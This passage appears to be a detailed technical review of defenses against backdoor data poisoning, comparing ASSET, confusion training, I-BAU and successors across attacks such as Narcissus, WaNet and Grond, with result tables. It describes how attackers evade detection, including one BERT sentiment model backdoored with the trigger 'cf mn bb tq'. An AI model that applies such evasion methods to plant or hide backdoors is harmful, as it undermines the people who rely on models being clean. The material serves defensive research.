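Confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, also uses a clean set to force a difference between clean and poisoned examples. It trains a model on the suspect data together with clean images that carry random wrong labels. These labels change at every step, so the model can't memorize them, and the mislabeled images get more weight in training than the suspect data. They prevent the model from learning what the classes really look like, but it can still learn the link between trigger and target class because none of the clean images contains the trigger. At the end, the method flags the examples whose given labels the model still predicts as suspicious. It repeats this over several rounds, each time dropping the examples that the model fits worst.

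In 20 tests on CIFAR-10 and road signs, Qi and colleagues' method caught at least 94.2% of the poisoned images, with false positive rates of at most 3.5%. It also worked on ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, and on a malware dataset. The team did not test it against the Narcissus attack. The method was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121.

Pan and colleagues overstate what confusion training requires when they say it needs at least 2,000 labeled clean examples. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 by default, but they took the labels from the backdoored model's own predictions and tested sets as small as 250. With 250, detection stayed at 84.3% or higher, but the false positive rate reached 21.4% for one attack. In the ASSET experiments, Pan and colleagues gave 1,000 clean images to every method that could use them. That is half the default for confusion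 training and may have raised its false positive rate.

### Results in supervised training

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven detectors on CIFAR-10. Spectral, Spectre, Beatrix and Activation Clustering look for unusual patterns inside the backdoored model. ABL looks for examples the model learns unusually early, and Strip disturbs each image and checks whether the prediction changes. The table compares ASSET with the seventh detector, confusion training, which was the strongest. Label-consistent and Sleeper Agent are clean-label attacks, like Narcissus.

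| Attack (poison ratio) | ASSET: true / false positives | Confusion training: true / false positives | Attack success: no defense | After ASSET | After confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (5%) | 99.5% / 0.55% | 99.0% / 3.72% | 96.5% | 2.68% | 3.42% |
| Blended (5%) | 100% / 0.00% | 98.1% / 4.53% | 94.9% | 0.44% | 31.3% |
| WaNet (10%) | 90.7% / 8.09% | 95.8% / 2.64% | 99.4% | 1.89% | 0.53% |
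| ISSBA (1%) | 95.6% / 0.36% | 96.6% / 4.37% | 92.6% | 1.55% | 1.12% |
| Label-consistent (1%) | 96.2% / 0.75% | 100% / 9.01% | 100% | 1.16% | 0.44% |
| Sleeper Agent (1%) | 96.6% / 0.39% | 95.2% / 5.44% | 76.7% | 1.14% | 2.16% |
| Narcissus (0.05%) | 92.0% / 0.34% | 0.00% / 5.54% | 99.7% | 9.68% | 100% |
| Average | 95.8% / 1.49% | 83.5% / 5.03% | 94.3% | 2.65% | 19.9% |

ASSET's lead in average detection comes entirely from the Narcissus attack. On the other six attacks, confusion training detects an average of 97.5% of poisoned examples and ASSET 96.4%. ASSET discards less clean data on those six, with an average false positive rate of 1.7% compared with 5.0% for confusion training. Against Narcissus, ASSET did far better than any other defense; the next best, Beatrix, caught 3 of the 25 poisoned images (12.0%). Pan and colleagues attribute confusion training's failure on Narcissus to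 the trigger, which is built from features of the target class, so preventing the model from learning the class also prevents it from learning the trigger.

ASSET catches 23 of the 25 poisoned images in this attack. It also flags 0.34% of the 49,975 clean images, or about 170, so roughly one in eight flagged images is poisoned. For BadNets, about nine in ten flagged images are poisoned.

After filtering, the attack success rate for Narcissus was 9.68%, several times the rate for any other attack in the table. Pan and colleagues point out that this is below the 10% expected from random guessing, but a classifier with 94.9% accuracy isn't guessing, so some of the effect probably remains. The two missed images could be the cause, or the trigger may resemble the target class closely enough to mislead even a clean model.

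ASSET performed worst against WaNet, the attack that warps images. It missed about 465 of 5,000 poisoned images and discarded about 3,640 clean ones. The attack still failed on the filtered data, and accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.1%. The rule of thumb about 30 remaining poisoned examples doesn't transfer well to other attacks, because Narcissus succeeds with 25 poisoned examples in total and WaNet failed with about 465 remaining.

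In ordinary supervised training, ASSET most clearly outperformed confusion training when Pan and colleagues varied the amount of poison. They tested the BadNets and Blended attacks at five poison ratios from 0.05% to 50%, and ASSET never missed more than 17 poisoned images in a test. Confusion training missed 3,659 of 10,000 in the Blended test at 20%, and all 25,000 in both tests at 50%. Qi and colleagues, who developed confusion training, had tested it only up to 10%. When one dataset contained four attacks, each aimed at a different class, ASSET caught 95.2% of the poisoned images on average and confusion training caught 93.7%.

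ASSET took about an hour on one older graphics card, and half of that time went to training the backdoored model that its inner loop needs. Confusion training took 105 minutes. Most of the weaker methods added 1 to 13 minutes to the half hour of training.

### Self-supervised learning and fine-tuning

On unlabeled data, ASSET caught an average of 95.0% of the poisoned images across three attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.7% for Beatrix, the best rival. Strip and confusion training need labels, and Pan and colleagues had to adapt the other five rivals to this setting. CTRL is the most informative of the three attacks because it is the only one that works well when there is no defense. ASSET caught 97.4% of its poisoned images and cut the attack success rate from 81.4% to 2.47%. Beatrix came closer to ASSET on this attack, catching 73.4% and leaving a success rate of 16.8%. ASSET's detection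 rate stayed above 91% with four different self-supervised training methods on CIFAR-10, and above 88% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

When the data is unlabeled, the defender doesn't know how many outputs the detector should have. Pan and colleagues tried 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 against CTRL, and the detection rate stayed between 92.6% and 97.4%. A rough guess is therefore good enough, though with 1,000 outputs the false positive rate rose to 2.81%, which wastes some clean data.

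For fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ASSET averaged 97.2% over four attacks, and the best rival, Spectre, averaged 70.4%. This lead of 26.8 points is smaller than the 33.2% in the paper's abstract, and it depends on the dataset. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, ASSET averaged 96.8% and confusion training 94.0%. Confusion training averaged only 63.8% on CIFAR-10 because it flagged nothing in the Blended test.

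In the Blended attack on STL-10, a small difference in detection had a large effect on the attack's success. Confusion training caught 98.7% of the poisoned images and left an attack success rate of 90.2%, while ASSET caught 99.6% and left a rate of 1.44%. ASSET's results after filtering were weaker in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, with attack success rates of up to 16.2% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on STL-10, which count as successful defenses only under the paper's 20% threshold.

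### An attacker who knows about ASSET

Pan and colleagues also attacked their own defense. Their strongest attacker knows the whole procedure, the network designs and the defender's clean set. The attacker trains a copy of the detector, then adds noise to each poisoned image to lower the copy's loss on that image. The defender then runs ASSET from the beginning on the altered images.

Detection fell to 60.6% for BadNets, 41.4% for the label-consistent attack and 36.0% for Narcissus, but stayed at 98.1% for Blended. The altered images still differ from clean ones, so Le Cam's bound still implies that a perfect detector exists, but ASSET no longer comes close to perfect detection. The noise also often weakened the attacks by obscuring the trigger. Without any defense, the success rate of Narcissus dropped from 99.7% to 25.3%. After filtering, only BadNets succeeded more than half the time,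 at 58.3%, though two other attacks stayed slightly above 20%.

To remove the backdoor, Pan and colleagues had the model unlearn the flagged examples by training it to get their given labels wrong. This reduced the BadNets attack success rate to 3.21%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.4%. Unlearning also removed the label-consistent backdoor, but accuracy dropped from 93.9% to 71.2% because ASSET had wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean images, so the model unlearned a lot of correct data. A defender can notice this damage by measuring accuracy on labeled clean images before and after unlearning.

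ASSET still worked when the attacker didn't know the defender's network design. When the attacker prepared the noise on a ResNet-18 and the defender used a VGG-16, ASSET detected at least 83.4% of the poisoned examples in each attack, and no attack succeeded more than 8.64% of the time after filtering. For Sleeper Agent, however, the reported false positive rate was 47.1%. Accuracy was the same as without filtering, which is surprising if ASSET really discarded almost half of the clean data.

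These tests don't show how well ASSET would do against a determined attacker, who could plan for the defender's retraining and try to fool the inner loop directly. The attacker in these tests does neither, and the noise targets a fixed copy of the outer detector.

### Text, and the choice of clean set

In the paper's one text experiment, Pan and colleagues inserted the nonsense string "cf mn bb tq" into 10% of the training sentences for a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT. ASSET caught every poisoned sentence with a false positive rate of 3.77%, and the attack success rate after filtering was 10.3%. Activation Clustering, the only other defense tested, caught 79.8% of the poisoned sentences and left an attack success rate of 68.4%. A fixed nonsense string is an easy trigger, so this result is little evidence of how well ASSET would catch subtler ones.

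The size of the clean set hardly affects how well ASSET detects BadNets and Blended images. With only 10 clean images, ASSET still caught 98.2% of BadNets images and all Blended ones, with false positive rates of 1.04% and 0.18%, respectively. Pan and colleagues did not repeat this test with Narcissus or WaNet.

The contents of the clean set matter far more than its size. On CIFAR-10, ASSET detected 98.6% of BadNets images when the clean set came from the similar CIFAR-100, and 87.3% when it came from STL-10. When the clean set contained road signs, ASSET flagged every clean training image and no poisoned ones. Contamination is just as harmful. One poisoned image among 1,000 in the clean set lowered detection from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 9.16%. A defender using ASSET is therefore better off with a few dozen carefully checked images than with a thousand of uncertain origin.

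## How both defenses fared against later attacks and in other groups' tests

Most outside tests of I-BAU appear in papers that introduce a rival defense or a new attack, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than an older one. I-BAU's default settings perform poorly on some networks, so a bad result may reflect poor tuning. Such a result is stronger evidence against the defense when several groups report it or when the test includes a control that rules out other explanations.

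### One trigger for every image

I-BAU searches for a single pattern that causes errors when added to any clean image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) that this search gives no guarantee against attacks that use a different trigger for each image, or a trigger that isn't an added pattern.

They ran I-BAU with BackdoorBench's recommended settings on a residual network, with a poison ratio of 10% and a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the IAB attack, which computes a trigger for each image, still succeeded 63.36% of the time, far above the 9.58% that Zeng and colleagues had reported. But I-BAU cut the success rate of ISSBA, which also varies its trigger, from 97.86% to 2.17%, and that of WaNet from 89.73% to 3.37%. Across seven attacks, the average success rate after I-BAU was 15.32%, about half that of the next best existing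 defense, Neural Cleanse (29.96%).

I-BAU did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After the defense, six attacks still succeeded 84.18% of the time on average, and BadNets succeeded 98.31% of the time. The objection can't explain this result, because BadNets puts the same patch on every image. Neural Cleanse reduced the same backdoor's success rate to 0.10%, so the model could be repaired.

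The group's own method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), searches for a separate change to each image. It keeps a copy of the original backdoored model and looks for altered images *x̃* that satisfy

$$h(\tilde{x}) = h_{\text{bd}}(\tilde{x}) \neq y$$

where *h*<sub>bd</sub> is the original model, *h* is the model under repair and *y* is the correct label. In other words, both models must make the same mistake. Wei and colleagues prove that if a triggered image fooled the original model and still fools the repaired one, it has this property, provided the trigger is small enough for the search to cover. SAU then trains the model to answer correctly, or at least differently from the original. It ignores mistakes that only one of the models makes, since these don't help to remove the backdoor and training on them costs accuracy.

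SAU left an average attack success rate of 2.51% on CIFAR-10, with slightly higher clean accuracy than I-BAU (90.41% compared with 88.87%). The search for shared mistakes is essential. Replacing it with an ordinary adversarial search on Tiny-ImageNet raised the Blended attack's success rate from 1.02% to 69.22%. The full version of SAU left an average success rate of 14.62% on that dataset, almost all of it due to WaNet, which still succeeded 85.75% of the time. WaNet's largest pixel change there averages 0.348, but SAU searches only for changes of up to 0.2. Any defense that limits the size of the changes it searches for has this weakness, including I-BAU.

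### The same attacks in different hands

Three later papers report I-BAU scores that can be compared across groups. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) examines whether repaired models stay repaired. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a new attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to I-BAU. The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after I-BAU was applied in each group's tests, all of which used 18-layer residual networks. SIG is another clean-label attack.

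| Attack | Wei and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.21% | 1.61% | 76.02% | 1.50% |
| Blended | 13.99% | 5.77% | 8.84% | 46.40% |
| Label-consistent | – | 2.49% | 5.11% | – |
| WaNet | 3.37% | – | 0.81% | 2.80% |
| IAB | 63.36% | – | 15.68% | 4.30% |
| ISSBA | 2.17% | 1.63% | – | 9.60% |
| SIG | 1.28% | – | – | 93.62% |
| Narcissus | – | – | 51.74% | 99.68% |

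For several attacks, the result depends more on who ran the test than on which attack it was. Results for IAB range from 4.30% to 63.36%, which weakens the evidence that image-specific triggers defeat I-BAU. The setups differed. Xu and colleagues gave I-BAU only 500 clean images, 1% of the training data, which may be why it failed on BadNets, the simplest attack in the table. For SIG, Wei and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, while Zhu and colleagues poisoned 2.5% and used a different target class.

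Two weaknesses recur across groups. The first is that I-BAU does poorly on datasets with many classes. In three groups' tests on 200 classes, it failed to bring the success rate of BadNets, the simplest attack, below 20%. The rate was 98.31% in the SAU paper, 38.86% in Zhu and colleagues' test on Tiny-ImageNet, and 26.06% in Xu and colleagues' test on a subset of ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues also found that I-BAU cut average clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 47.20% to 37.00%.

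The second is Narcissus, whose trigger is hard to separate from the real features of the target class. Two groups tested I-BAU against it on four datasets, and the attack's success rate stayed above 50% in all five tests. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the success rate to 10.30%. Their own method, BI-BAU, reduced it to 2.24%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 82.30%.

### Backdoors that return after brief retraining

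A repair can stop the trigger from working while the model keeps much of what it learned about the backdoor. Min and colleagues tested for this by retraining repaired models for five passes through 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of them poisoned. A model that has really lost the backdoor should not relearn it from so few poisoned images.

One control was a model that had never had a backdoor. The other was a backdoored model that they had repaired by fine-tuning it on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. The table gives attack success rates at a 5% poison ratio.

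| Attack | I-BAU, before retraining | I-BAU, after | Repair with the real trigger, after | Never backdoored, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.61% | 100% | 1.08% | 0.20% |
| Blended | 5.77% | 100% | 4.93% | 8.12% |
| ISSBA | 1.63% | 93.99% | 2.47% | 1.26% |
| Label-consistent | 2.49% | 99.29% | 0.41% | 1.33% |

The other four practical defenses failed too, with attack success rates of at least 54.93% after retraining, so poor tuning of I-BAU can't be the whole explanation. The effect varies with the network. On the larger ResNet-50, retraining brought BadNets back to only 17.94% and the label-consistent attack to 23.73%, although Blended and ISSBA returned to above 92%.

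This is a practical risk for anyone who repairs a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on data from the web. Min and colleagues also describe an attack that leaves the repaired model's weights unchanged and adds a faint extra pattern to each triggered image. It raised attack success rates by an average of 66.13 percentage points across five defenses. They say the attack needs only queries to the model, but preparing the pattern involves a retrained copy of the repaired model, so the attacker needs more than query access. When the attacker prepared for one defense and the defender had used another, the average success rate was 32.1%.

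To find out why the backdoors return, the team mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored original. The attack success rate passed 20% for the practical defenses once the original made up more than half of the mixture, but it stayed low for the repair that used the real trigger until the original's share exceeded 80%. The practical defenses seem to stop changing the model as soon as the trigger no longer works, when its weights are still close to those of a version in which the trigger works.

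Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing the weights away from the original. It first uses another method, BTI-DBF, to reconstruct an approximate trigger, then trains on clean images and images with that trigger, all correctly labeled. Each update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}\right)$$

where *W* is the current weights, *W*<sub>0</sub> the backdoored weights, *L* the prediction error and *η* the learning rate. PAM computes the gradient at a point a distance *ρ* back toward the backdoored model. The trigger works better at that point, so the gradient continues to correct the backdoor after the current model has stopped responding to it.

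With PAM, the average attack success rate over the four attacks was 4.55% after retraining, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by about two points. However, Min and colleagues set *ρ* to 0.9 for two of the attacks and 0.5 for the others, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to tune for. For Blended, the success rate rose back to 33.29% with a *ρ* of 0.1, compared with 2.69% at 0.5. Min and colleagues suggest choosing *ρ* so that clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, stays above a fixed level such as 92%.

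PAM did far worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where ten attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 45.18% after retraining. They blame PAM's dependence on a reconstructed trigger. That is a reasonable explanation for attacks such as Narcissus, but less convincing for BadNets, whose success rate after retraining was 58.10% in their test and 3.90% in the original one. Older defenses often do worse in papers that introduce their successors, and this may have happened to PAM.

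### Unlearning as forgetting

BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) builds on continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Such models often forget an earlier task when they learn a new one, especially when the two tasks are similar. Zhu and colleagues treat the backdoor as one task and ordinary classification as another. The best unlearning task would directly oppose the backdoor and overlap as little as possible with ordinary classification.

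BI-BAU alternates between an inner search and an outer update, as I-BAU does, but changes both steps. The inner search alters each image so that it fools the original backdoored model while the current model can still recognize it. The outer update trains the current model on these images with correct labels. It also steers changes away from weights that matter for clean images and toward weights that matter for the backdoor. One version works when the target class is unknown.

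After retraining on CIFAR-10, that version had an average attack success rate of 12.48% over ten attacks, close to the 10.04% for a repair that used the real trigger. In a smaller comparison on four attacks, the average was 65.67% with plain adversarial training and 5.50% with BI-BAU, so most of the effect comes from the added terms. Accuracy, however, fell from 90.32% to 84.18% over the ten attacks. Results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where the average attack success rate after retraining was 31.91% and the rate for SIG returned to 96.72%. Zhu and colleagues also used different settings for the harder attacks, which again requires knowledge that a defender lacks.

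They left I-BAU out of their retraining tests but measured how closely the activity inside its repaired models resembled that of the backdoored originals. Their formula gives a clean model a score of about 0.12 and the backdoored model about 0.88. After I-BAU, the WaNet model scored 0.68 even though the attack succeeded only 2.80% of the time. This fits the idea that I-BAU hides some backdoors without removing them. The measure is rough, though. The Narcissus model scored lower, at 0.60, even though its backdoor still worked almost fully.

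Zhu and colleagues adapted BI-BAU to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and left language models to future work. They also tested BI-BAU against an attacker who entangles the backdoor with the features of the target class. It still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy dropped from about 92% to 75%.

### Backdoors spread across the weights

Defenses that prune or fine-tune a model work best when a few neurons are responsible for most of the backdoor's effect. Xu and colleagues examined 12 existing attacks and 17 defenses and found that backdoors are usually concentrated in this way. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one pruning or fine-tuning defense, by their lenient standard of a success rate below 60%. The most reliable defense was FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model in a way that shrinks unusually large weights. It reduced the success rates of all 12 attacks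 to below 24%.

I-BAU brought the success rates of eight of the 12 attacks below 20%. The exceptions were BadNets, Narcissus, Adap-Blend (37.31%) and DFBA, which edits the model's weights directly and still succeeded every time.

Xu and colleagues then built Grond, an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The attacker must control training, so Grond threatens people who use models trained by someone else. The table shows I-BAU's results against Grond.

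| Dataset and poison ratio | Attack success, no defense | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 98.04% | 93.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 93.51% | 91.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 92.91% | 79.68% |
| Road signs, 1.74% | 95.36% | 94.30% |
| ImageNet subset, 0.25% | 94.11% | 87.75% |

Grond's trigger is a single faint pattern added to every image, the kind of trigger I-BAU searches for. On CIFAR-10, it changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, so its size is at most 1.74 by I-BAU's measure, below the limit of 10 in the original tests. The trigger therefore fits I-BAU's assumption, but the repair still fails. I-BAU did better on some other networks. In one test on VGG16, it reduced Grond's success rate from 95.31% to 14.53%. But when the attacker had used a VGG16 to compute the trigger, the rate after I-BAU was 76.51%.

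No one has proposed a repair. Xu and colleagues tried two defenses designed to counter Grond. One pruned the neurons that responded most to the real trigger, but this damaged clean accuracy. The other added noise to the weights, and the backdoor survived even when the noise had cut accuracy by ten points. Zhu and colleagues did not include Grond in their tests of BI-BAU.

### Indirect evidence on ASSET

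Xu and colleagues didn't test ASSET, but they tested its closest rival, confusion training, on training data poisoned by Grond. At a 5% poison ratio, confusion training caught 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images. At 1%, it caught only 208 of 500 and also flagged 6,690 clean images. They attribute the poor result to the trigger being made of features of the target class, as Pan and colleagues did when confusion training failed on Narcissus. ASSET succeeded against Narcissus, so it might do better than confusion training against Grond.

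| Assumption that failed | Main evidence | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU: one trigger works on every image | IAB left at 63.36% in one test, but 4.30% in another | SAU |
| I-BAU: the backdoor is separable from real features | Narcissus left above 50% in five tests | BI-BAU, with a loss of accuracy |
| I-BAU: a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone | Return to at least 93.99% after retraining on ResNet-18 at a 5% poison ratio | PAM or BI-BAU |
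| I-BAU: robustness to the worst pattern it finds removes the backdoor | Grond left at 79.68% to 93.92% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 | None |
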